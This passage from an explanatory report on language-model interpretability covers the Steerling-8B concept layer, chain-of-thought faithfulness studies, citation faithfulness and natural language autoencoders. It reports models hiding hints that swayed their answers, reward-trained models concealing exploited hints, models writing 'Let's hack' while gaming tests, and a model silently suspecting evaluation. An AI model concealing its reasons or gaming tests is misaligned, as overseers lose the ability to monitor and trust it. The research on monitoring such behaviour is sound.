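Two further measures are meant to make the model use its concepts as intended. Early in training, the final layer receives the correct concept labels instead of the model's own guesses, which makes it harder for the named concepts to carry other information. The share of correct labels falls to half during the main run and to zero in a shorter second stage. In a trial with 1.5 billion parameters, the match between tokens and concept names scored about 2.6 out of 5, instead of 3.7, when the share fell to zero during the main run. Training also randomly drops some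 of the residual so that the final layer doesn't depend on it too heavily.

Removing the residual would have given complete coverage. Madsen and colleagues tried this with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but they kept the residual after accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, fell from about 36% to 31%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. The model without a residual still had all its unnamed concepts, so a model limited to named concepts would probably have lost even more.

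### Does the cost grow with the model?

To measure how the concept layer affects loss, Madsen and colleagues trained next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. For each of these four families, they trained models of several sizes at four computing budgets and estimated the lowest achievable loss at each budget. They then fitted curves to predict the loss at larger budgets. The ranges in the table are 90% confidence intervals.

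| Family | Exponent of loss against compute | Fall in loss with ten times the compute | Estimated lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 12.9% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 14.9% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.058 to −0.049) | 11.5% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 15.3% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

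Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer imposes a small, fixed offset on scaling rather than a growing penalty. But the offset is in the exponents, so it doesn't mean a constant gap in performance. Taken literally, the table implies that models with concepts improve faster and eventually overtake ordinary ones.

More likely, as Madsen and colleagues also say, the smallest concept models started at a disadvantage because the library is the same size in every model. The concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters when the rest of the model has 10 million, but 4% in Steerling-8B. The disadvantage shrinks as the models grow, which makes the curve look steeper. This is good news for large models, but it makes the fitted curves a poor guide to how much the concept layer will reduce performance in the long run. The 4% also assumes a library of the same size. Madsen and colleagues hope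 to reach millions of concepts, and each named concept in Steerling-8B takes 8,192 parameters, so a million of them would take 8.2 billion, more than the whole model has now.

The models with and without concepts also overlap only over a tenfold range of training compute, from $10^{19}$ to $10^{20}$ operations. The "three orders of magnitude" in the paper's abstract must therefore include Steerling-8B, which used $7.6 \times 10^{22}$. Madsen and colleagues report no matching 8-billion-parameter model without the concept layer. Comparing Steerling-8B with such a model would test their claim most directly, but it would be expensive, since the main training run took 320 graphics processors about three weeks.

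They did use the small diffusion models with concepts to predict Steerling-8B's loss, and got 2.61 when the measured loss was 2.72. The model therefore gave the correct tokens roughly 10% less probability than predicted. That is fairly accurate for an extrapolation to about 250 times the compute, and much better than the 2.25 that a straight-line fit gave. They give no confidence interval for the 2.61, and the wide interval in the table's last row suggests that the curve is loosely determined. A developer could use such a prediction to plan a larger interpretable model, but it doesn't show how much better an ordinary one would have been.

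On seven benchmarks, the base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size, released from 2023 to 2025, were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute and averaged 57.8%. Steerling-8B's average is about 11% lower, close to the "approximately 10%" that Madsen and colleagues report. It beats Llama 2 and DeepSeek 7B but trails OLMo 2, the best of the six, by almost 16 points. The gap was wider between versions trained to follow instructions. On six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6%, which is 26% below the five peers' average of 45.4%.

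None of these averages comes with a confidence interval. The models also differ in data, compute and design, so the benchmarks can't show how much of the gap is due to the concept layer. They do show that a model with such a layer can be useful, which earlier interpretable models of this kind had not shown at this scale.

### How much the named concepts explain

Madsen and colleagues measure coverage with a score they call concept contribution:

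$$\frac{|\hat{k}^{T}W_y| + |\hat{u}^{T}W_y|}{|\hat{k}^{T}W_y| + |\hat{u}^{T}W_y| + |\varepsilon^{T}W_y|}$$

Concept contribution was 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% after instruction training. But this figure includes the unnamed concepts, which a person can't understand without further work. In the invented "Austin" example, the named concepts contribute 2.7, the unnamed ones 2.3 and the residual 1.0, so concept contribution is 5.0/6.0, or 83%. The named share is only 2.7/6.0, or 45%. If the named concepts had contributed 0.3 and the unnamed ones 4.7, the named share would fall to 5%, but concept contribution would still be 83%.

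Madsen and colleagues give only the combined figure, so the share from named concepts in Steerling-8B is unknown. One of their trials suggests that the unnamed concepts matter a lot. When they compressed only the unnamed part of the layer in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, concept contribution fell from about 90% to 80%. They have released Steerling-8B, so anyone with the computing power could calculate the named share by removing one term from the top of the formula. Until someone does, 87.6% shouldn't be read as the share of a prediction that people can understand.

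Concept contribution also uses absolute values. If named concepts add 5 to a token's score, unnamed concepts subtract 4 and the residual adds 1, concept contribution is 90%, even though the residual supplies half of the final score of 2.

The concept loss, which measures how well the model recognises concepts, is hard to interpret for a different reason. Almost every concept is absent from any given chunk, so a model can have a low loss without recognising any concepts. Steerling-8B's loss is 0.002. The labelling model assigned about eight concepts to each held-out chunk, and at that rate a model that ignored the text and gave all 33,732 concepts the same low probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. A measure covering only the concepts present would be more informative.

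Madsen and colleagues also report that interpretability improves with scale. Their four measures improved as the small models grew, but the forecasts for larger models are uncertain. The fitted ceiling for the match between tokens and names is 3.92 out of 5, with a 90% interval from 3.79 to 5, so larger models might stay close to Steerling-8B's 3.77 or approach a perfect score. For the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, where lower is better, the actual value was 1.55. This was better than the 2.16 forecast from compute alone, but worse than the 0.62 forecast by a second method, which used model size and data separately and fitted the small models more closely. Instruction training then raised the overlap to 2.86.

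Steering gives a more practical test of whether the concepts work as controls. Madsen and colleagues sampled 72 concepts and had Mistral rate each text from 0 to 2 for how strongly it expressed the concept and how well it read:

| | Concept | Quality | Combined (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run, describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Main run, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
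| After the second stage, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering made the concept more prominent than a prompt did, but the text read worse. After the second stage, which trained the model to respond to steering, its combined score nearly matched the earlier model's score with prompting. Madsen and colleagues don't report the later model's prompting score, which might also have improved. Steering could still be useful for suppressing a concept, since a user can't override it by rewording a prompt.

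Steerling-8B can also retrieve passages from its training data that resemble its output. If it writes that Austin is the capital of Texas, it might find a page that says so. But the model may not have learned the fact from that page. It may have seen the fact thousands of times, and deleting the page might change nothing. Madsen and colleagues say that they measure similarity and not influence, which would require estimating how the model would behave if it had trained on different data.

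The similarity is also indirect. Their own standard is to compare texts in the model's internal representation. But a different model produced the stored representations of the training text, so a small extra network has to translate Steerling-8B's representations before the search. This is a useful way to look for supporting documents, much like a search engine.

### Other ways to build it in

Backpack language models give each word several fixed "sense vectors", which roughly correspond to its meanings. The word "bank" might have one for money and another for rivers. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of these vectors, so an engineer can edit one sense of a word without retraining the model. However, according to Gao and colleagues, a sum may not capture meanings that depend on how words interact. The meaning of "not bad", for example, isn't simply the meaning of "not"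 plus that of "bad".

Codebook features replace each hidden state with a combination of a few entries from a learned list. The method needs no labelled concepts. People can study when each entry appears, but they still have to work out what it means, as with Steerling-8B's unnamed concepts. Researchers have tested the method only on relatively small models and a few tasks.

PRISM, a 2026 design, builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. Its link to the training data is therefore part of the computation, whereas Steerling-8B relies on a separate search. Madsen and colleagues report that PRISM finds related training examples about 500 times faster than methods that estimate influence, and that PRISM and Backpack models are substantially smaller than Steerling-8B.

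OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers are designed to make the steps inside a model readable, which a concept layer near the output can't do. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues force most of a model's weights to be zero during training, so each neuron has only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they then remove everything the model doesn't need, leaving a small circuit whose neurons often match natural concepts and whose connections are few enough for a person to follow.

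Weight-sparse transformers run inefficiently on current hardware, lose some capability and are hard to scale. In a post about the work, *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the team says it eventually hopes to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3 (2020). Steerling-8B covers far more text today but explains much less of its internal computation.

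### Reading ordinary models after training

All these designs require training a new model. The alternative is to interpret ordinary models after training. Madsen and colleagues object that ordinary training does nothing to make a model's parts readable, and they criticise two common methods for finding readable parts.

A probe is a small classifier used to detect a concept in a model's hidden state. It might detect that a text is about Texas even if the model never uses that information to choose its next word. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the hidden state as a combination of a few features. Madsen and colleagues cite evidence that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features, and that partly random ones do as well as fully trained ones on some tests. Such features may look convincing even if the model doesn't use them. Madsen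 and colleagues grant that either method can succeed, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee it.

These objections apply less to interpreting a model's neurons directly. Neurons are part of the model, so they meet the nativeness condition, and researchers don't need a second network to find them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. It also uses neurons to trace which parts of a model cause particular behaviours. If the sparsity result holds widely, it removes one of the main reasons for using autoencoders.

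According to the newsletter Hyperdimensional, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that neurons may have seemed unreadable because of early tools, small models and the expectation that each neuron would represent a noun, such as "car". Cammarata now thinks of neurons as gates that control what passes through the network. Their meanings can build up during training. A neuron might begin by firing on the letters "iy", come to fire on "diy", and then on "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think these inputs were unrelated.

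The danger is that a clever reader can find a theme in almost any list. Hyperdimensional imagines a neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, and suggests it might detect things made in Italy. That would be a discovery only if the neuron also fired for other Italian products and not for similar products from elsewhere. Shone and Dunlap's work for Anthropic is stronger evidence here because they also checked what neurons add to the output. Hyperdimensional also cautions that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about neurons but wrong about how much follows from that.

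Even if most neurons have one clear meaning, a complete explanation of one answer could be very long, because a single fact usually depends on many neurons, as Shone and Dunlap found. Steerling-8B limits the list to 160 concepts per score, although up to 128 of those have no name. Its vocabulary also stays the same if its developers retrain it, whereas someone would have to interpret the neurons of each new ordinary model from scratch. A fixed vocabulary only partly solves the problem that equally accurate models can work differently, because "Texas geography" might contribute a lot to an answer in one version of the model and very little in another.

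Building a concept into a model doesn't guarantee that the concept can be used to steer it. When Madsen and colleagues tested steering after the main training run, it had no effect for about a third of the less common concepts, at any strength they tried. They attribute this to the model not having been trained with such changes. Switching off a neuron in an ordinary model can likewise put the model in a state that didn't occur in training.

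A practical advantage of interpreting models after training is that researchers can do it with the most capable models, which already exist. If neurons turn out to be as readable as Cammarata thinks, it will be hard to justify training a weaker model to get named concepts, except for organisations that need to fix the vocabulary in advance. Guide Labs' approach looks better if the neurons with clear meanings explain only a small part of what models do. To compare the two approaches, researchers could train two models on the same data, one with a concept layer and one without, and spend the same effort on understanding each, then ask people to predict how particular changes would affect each model's output.

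The two approaches can also work together. Gao and colleagues suggest using post-hoc tools to check models that are interpretable by design. Steerling-8B needs such tools because three-quarters of its concepts have no name until somebody studies them after training.

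## Using a language model's own words or citations as its explanation

Most people who want an explanation from a language model ask it for one. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers, explain the answer afterwards, or cite sources. Asking requires no concept layer or research team, works with nearly every current model, and produces an explanation anyone can read.

The three kinds of text are faithful under different conditions. Written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, is faithful if the written steps led to the answer and leave out no important influence. An explanation written after the answer is faithful if it correctly describes what led to the answer. A citation is faithful if the model used the cited passage to write the sentence that cites it.

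Training does not guarantee that a language model's explanation accurately describes how it reached its answer. Once a model has learned to imitate human explanations, further training mostly rewards it for correct answers or for replies that people like. A model can earn both rewards while giving a false explanation.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Written reasoning can influence a model's answer because each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured this influence in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. One question asked what percentage of "Huhulians" own at least four televisions, given that 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly multiplied these to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's reasoning and let the model continue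 from there. It calculated 6%, which was not among the answer options, and chose 4.67%. The edit changed the answer, so the model was using its written reasoning.

They also cut the reasoning short at different points to see whether the model would still give the same answer. On algebra problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, and the model got 82% to 96% of those questions right without reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit didn't come merely from having more tokens to compute with. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning.

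These results come from a 2023 model that wrote about four sentences per question. Developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length. The tests also don't rule out that an answer depends on both the written steps and something left out of them.

### The hint experiment

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation leaves out something that influenced its answer by adding a known influence to the prompt. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the example questions so that their correct answers followed a pattern. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that these cues systematically changed the models' answers without appearing in their reasoning.

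The procedure has since become fairly standard. A model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. It then gets the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C". If it switches to C, researchers check whether it mentions the professor in its reasoning.

Suppose someone runs this on 100 questions with four options each and gets these invented results:

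| After the hint, the model | Questions | Reasoning mentions the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its answer | 60 | Not counted |
| Switches to an option that was not hinted | 10 | Not counted |
| Switches to the hinted option | 30 | 12 |

Of the 30 answers that switched to the hinted option, 12 have reasoning that mentions the hint, so the faithfulness rate is 12/30, or 40%. But models sometimes change their answers for no particular reason. Another 10 answers switched to one of the two remaining options, about 5 to each, so about 5 of the 30 switches to the hinted option would probably have happened anyway. If none of those 5 mention the hint, the corrected rate is 12/25, or 48%. Someone who read all 100 pieces of reasoning would still miss the hint's influence in about 13 of them.

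A low rate shows that the reasoning leaves things out. Even when the rate is high, the reasoning may omit influences other than the one the researchers planted.

### How often models mention the hint

Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models rewarded in training for exploiting such hints used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

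Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The rates for individual models ran from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no strong relation to size. They also depended on the hint:

| Source of the hinted answer | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
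|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% |
| What an automatic grader is said to expect | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its score in the earlier one. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judges used different criteria. The choice of judge alone can make a large difference, as a second method of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6% instead of 69.7%. It therefore makes little sense to speak of a model as having a single faithfulness rate, though comparisons within one study are still informative.

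A user who reads only the final answer is much less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, though the user is equally uninformed either way.

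Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They measured how often each model followed a simple hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it picked the hinted option without the hint. The result ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron3-120B to 38 points for GPT-5.5, one of the most capable models tested. But each model answered only 60 questions, and OpenAI shows outsiders only a summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of the hint.

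*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) examined 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought and found that about 21.7% relied on the written reasoning as an explanation. Their systems or safety arguments would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful.

### Is an omission a falsehood?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint experiment counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A few sentences can't describe everything that happens in a large network, so leaving out the hint doesn't make the other steps false.

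They tested three small models and first reproduced the usual result, that at least 80% of the reasoning texts failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then tested those texts in other ways, including deleting the reasoning to see whether the answer changed and making the model unlearn single reasoning steps. For some models, at least half of the supposedly unfaithful texts that could be checked by unlearning contained a step that affected the answer. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. For instance, the professor's opinion might lead a model to list the evidence for C and skip the evidence for B. Every sentence in such a text could be true and contribute to the answer.

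*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models leave such influences out because sentences in a chain of thought mostly help the model do the next step, and mentioning the professor may not help with any step.

Zaman and Srivastava also make a weaker argument. They sampled many answers per question and measured the chance that at least one of 16 reasoning texts would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this was close to 90%. They infer that much of the omission comes from a lack of space. But if each text had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the result would be about the same ($1 - 0.87^{16}$, or about 89%), and a user normally reads only one text. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra samples hardly raised the chance of a mention.

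The objection shows that "unfaithful" is often too strong a word, but reasoning that leaves something out can still mislead a person who needs the missing information. For example, a model might turn down a tenant's request because of the tenant's surname, while its reasoning lists only true facts about the boiler.

### Useful but fragile

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a model's written reasoning is worth reading even when it is incomplete. Models that exploit a flaw in a test or follow malicious instructions on a website have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning. An automatic monitor can catch such cases even if it misses others. One incriminating sentence is enough for a monitor, but the same text can fail as an explanation because of a single omission.

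They give habit and necessity as the two reasons why models reveal so much in their written reasoning. The necessity follows from how a transformer works. While it computes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform has to go through the written text, which serves as working memory. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* similarly treats the reasoning as a scratchpad rather than as the model's account of itself.

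If that is right, reasoning that a model needs should be harder to leave out than reasoning it could do without. Emmons and colleagues tested this on Gemini models in 2025 with hints that take work to decode. For example, a hint might give the option's number as the remainder when a long product is divided by 4, instead of stating "the answer is C". Dhoot and colleagues extended the test to their 11 models. For most of them, the rate of following these harder hints without mentioning them fell close to the level expected with no hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed the hints often, but almost always said so. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) also found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice that use.

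This is fairly strong support for the necessity argument on current models, with two complications. A model that ignores a hard hint may be unable to decode it, or may decline to use it once it has to write out its reasoning, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Difficulty also differs between models. Most of the 11 models needed written reasoning to multiply large numbers, but written reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points. As models learn to do more in a single pass, the necessity argument will apply to fewer tasks.

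Models mostly wrote out how they decoded a hint even when they could have done it silently, a habit that mattered more than Dhoot and colleagues expected. This is good news for now, but the habit depends on training. Dhoot and colleagues compared versions of the open model OLMo-3 saved at successive training stages. After training on example answers, the model's written reasoning often reached the right answer, noted that the hint disagreed, and described switching to the hinted answer. After the next stage, which trains on preferences between answers, the model followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own insight.

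Korbak and colleagues list other ways developers could lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Heavy training on correct answers alone could let the reasoning drift away from readable English. Rewarding reasoning for looking good could teach a model to leave out whatever looks bad. New designs might reason in lists of numbers instead of text. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well they can monitor each model and consider the result when deciding how to train it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two easy-to-compute measures: whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether it covers what is needed to reach the answer.

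### Explanations written after the answer

Unlike a scratchpad, an explanation written after the answer can't have influenced that answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, had already added 36 and 59 when it gave a false account of how it did so.

A user can make such explanations testable by asking the model for a counterfactual, which is a change to the input that would have changed its answer. Suppose a model marks a tenant's message as urgent and adds, "Without the baby, I would have marked it routine." A clerk can delete the mention of the baby and submit the message in a new conversation. If the label stays urgent, the explanation was wrong. The change should also be small. The model might correctly say that it would have marked a message about a new doormat as routine, but the clerk would not learn why it marked this one urgent.

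*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) notes that self-explanations are easy to get and often convincing. But *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) concludes that the counterfactuals that models generate about themselves are unreliable.

Developers could train models to explain themselves better if they had faithful explanations to train on. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has these and instead uses "pseudo-faithful" ones, which name the input word that a separate attribution method scores as most influential. A model trained this way learns to predict the attribution method's output, so its explanations reproduce that method's mistakes.

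### A source that supports the sentence, or one the model used

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document causally influenced the statement, so a correct citation can still be unfaithful. Suppose a housing association's chatbot tells a tenant that engineers attend gas leaks within 24 hours, and cites page 12 of the tenants' handbook, which does state this. The model may have written "24 hours" because that rule is common in its training text, then searched for a matching page.

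The association can test whether the chatbot used page 12 by changing the figure on that page from 24 hours to 12 in a test copy. If the chatbot's answer changes to 12 hours, it used the page. If the answer stays at 24 hours and still cites page 12, it didn't come from that page, and the citation would have become false as soon as the association changed its policy. Deleting the page is a less reliable test because, if page 40 repeats the promise, the answer may stay the same even though the model had used page 12.

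A correct citation is enough for a tenant who just wants to check the promise, but the association needs a faithful citation because it has to know that updating the handbook will update the answers.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) looked for post-rationalization, its term for adding citations to fit an answer. It studied a system from the company Cohere that drafts an answer without citations before producing one with them. The researchers took statements for which the model had cited a source, appended each to an unrelated document and ran the system again. The system cited the altered document in 116 of 936 cases (12%). They took this as a sign that the model was looking for text that matched what it was already going to write. That is plausible, but the altered document did contain the statement, so the model could also have taken it from there.

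Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this kind of test with an added control. On questions based on Wikipedia, about one citation in seven was unfaithful. They also tested three search agents trained from the same base model by rewarding correct answers. None was more faithful than the base model, and one was slightly less faithful. This is unsurprising, because a correct answer earns the same reward whichever source the model cites.

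In 2024, Slobodkin and colleagues proposed reversing the order, with a system that first chooses passages and then writes only from those. In the handbook example, the writing step would receive only the sentence about gas leaks from page 12. The citation would then identify the text that the writing step received, much as the marked words in a rationale model are the only words its predictor receives.

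Choosing pages before writing the answer removes one way for a citation to be unfaithful, since the writer can't use page 40 and cite page 12. The writer can still rely on what it learned in training, and a reader still can't see why the first step chose page 12. This order can also make answers worse. If page 30 sets a shorter limit for homes with infants and the first step misses it, the writer never receives that page. A system that cites afterwards can draw on the whole handbook, but its citations need a separate check. Running the altered-handbook test on both designs, with the same questions, would show how much the reversed order improves faithfulness and reduces completeness.

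### Putting a model's activations into words

All the explanations so far come from the model's ordinary output. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers published a way to get text from its activations, the lists of numbers that it computes at each layer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two modified copies of the model they want to study:

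1. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor receives only that description and tries to produce the original activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

They measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared error of always guessing the mean activation}}$$

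If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.8 and the reconstruction gives 0.2, the FVE is 0.75. The versions for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalise the verbaliser for drifting far from that style.

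The descriptions have helped people audit models. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance, and a separate method that traces the computation supported this.

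### What a good reconstruction proves

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, an account for general readers, considers a description good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that an accurate reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. For example, a verbaliser might write "mentions King Jungjong" whenever a passage concerns Korean court records, although most of these passages never mention the king. The reconstructor could learn what the phrase stands for and reconstruct the activations very well. The phrase would then work as a code, as when a selector marks "Hello" to signal "urgent", except that this code looks like a sensible English sentence.

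An earlier system of the same type shows that a description can identify an activation without fully describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers applied directly to the activations were better at telling what kind of text they came from. The system's developer, Chalnev, took the 95.7% result mainly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back worked.

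Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their descriptions contain many invented details. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, the descriptions quoted an introductory line, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that was not in the prompt. Given a text about a dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more often right when they were about the general theme rather than specifics, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

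*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the four versions that Anthropic released for open models and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in their descriptions had no support in the source text or contradicted it. A judge that saw only the description could still pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Lek, Xia and colleagues also trained their own versions, one of which described a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell and gave three other names. False or unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Anthropic had found that their rate stayed flat. The paper's alternative training method, Flow-NLA, slowed this increase and kept most of the gain in useful information.

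Those percentages somewhat overstate the problem, because a claim can lack support in the text and still describe the model correctly. For example, a claim that the model is planning to end a line with "rabbit" can be correct even if the word hasn't appeared yet.

Better evidence comes from changing the description and checking what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout one description, adjusted related words, and reconstructed activations from both versions. They then added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model ended its line with "mouse" or a rhyme for it. In another test, the model gave even numbers when asked for odd ones, because its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made it give odd numbers more often. The researchers infer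 that the description had captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice, but point out that it might represent an instruction or a tendency towards certain outputs, either of which would respond to the edit in the same way.

The method can also detect what a model's written reasoning leaves out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each test transcript and searched the method's descriptions of them for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced the suspicion. Among 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, however, the descriptions revealed the suspicion less often than the model's own words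 did, apparently because the 50 sampled tokens usually missed the relevant passage. Describing every token would avoid this problem, but each description takes about 500 tokens, so the researchers consider doing so impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

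## Testing whether a language system is interpretable

An explanation can be convincing but wrong about the system, so an assessor has to test it. It makes sense to run erasure, randomisation and intervention tests first because they need only the system and some computing time, while simulation and repair tests need people, whose time costs more.

Suppose a vendor offers the housing association a neural classifier that labels messages as urgent or routine. The classifier also scores each word by how much it raised the probability of "urgent", and the display highlights the highest-scoring words.

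### Erasure

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, defined two measures of whether highlighted words mattered to a prediction:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Here $x$ is the whole text, $r$ is the highlighted words, $x \setminus r$ is the text without them, and $m(\cdot)_j$ is the probability the model gives to the label it originally chose. With invented probabilities, the classifier might behave like this when its display highlights "smell gas":

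| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "urgent" |
|---|---|
| Hello again, I can smell gas in the hall, thanks | 0.95 |
| Hello again, I can in the hall, thanks | 0.35 |
| smell gas | 0.90 |

Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed, here 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, here 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. If comprehensiveness is negative, the model became more confident without the words that were supposed to support its prediction.

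Nobody would send the message "I can in the hall". The classifier learned from whole messages, so it might give 0.35 because the text is garbled, not because the mention of gas is gone. An assessor can check by deleting other words. If removing "the hall" also cuts the probability by about 0.6, the test has mostly measured the effect of broken sentences on the classifier.

Deletion can also make a good explanation look bad. If the tenant adds that the gas alarm is ringing, removing "smell gas" may barely change the probability, even though the classifier used both pieces of evidence.

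DeYoung and colleagues therefore also reported results for randomly chosen words. They deleted between 1% and 50% of each text, starting with the highest-scoring words, and averaged the effects. On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the effects of many small deletions, and 0.058 for random words. LIME has an advantage because the test also measures the effects of deletions.

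The results for attention weights on reports of medical trials are more worrying. Attention scored 0.506 at ranking the evidence that doctors had marked, against 0.014 for a random ranking. But its comprehensiveness was −0.002, about the same as the −0.001 for random words. Someone who judged the highlights by eye would have approved an explanation that had almost no connection to the prediction. The classifier was also poor at this task, which may partly explain the result.

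Replacing words is usually better than deleting them. "I can smell paint in the hall" is an ordinary sentence, so a lower probability is easier to interpret. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead compares pairs of real inputs, because artificial edits drift away from natural data. Developers can also train the model on masked words, as Steerling-8B's developers did. Retraining the classifier after each deletion would also adapt it to gaps, but the assessor would then be testing a different model.

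DeYoung and colleagues did not apply these measures to systems that select a rationale, which they regard as faithful by design. This exemption is too generous, because a selector that marks "Hello" as a code for the label "urgent" would have nearly perfect sufficiency. A person still has to check that the selected words are evidence for the label.

### Randomisation

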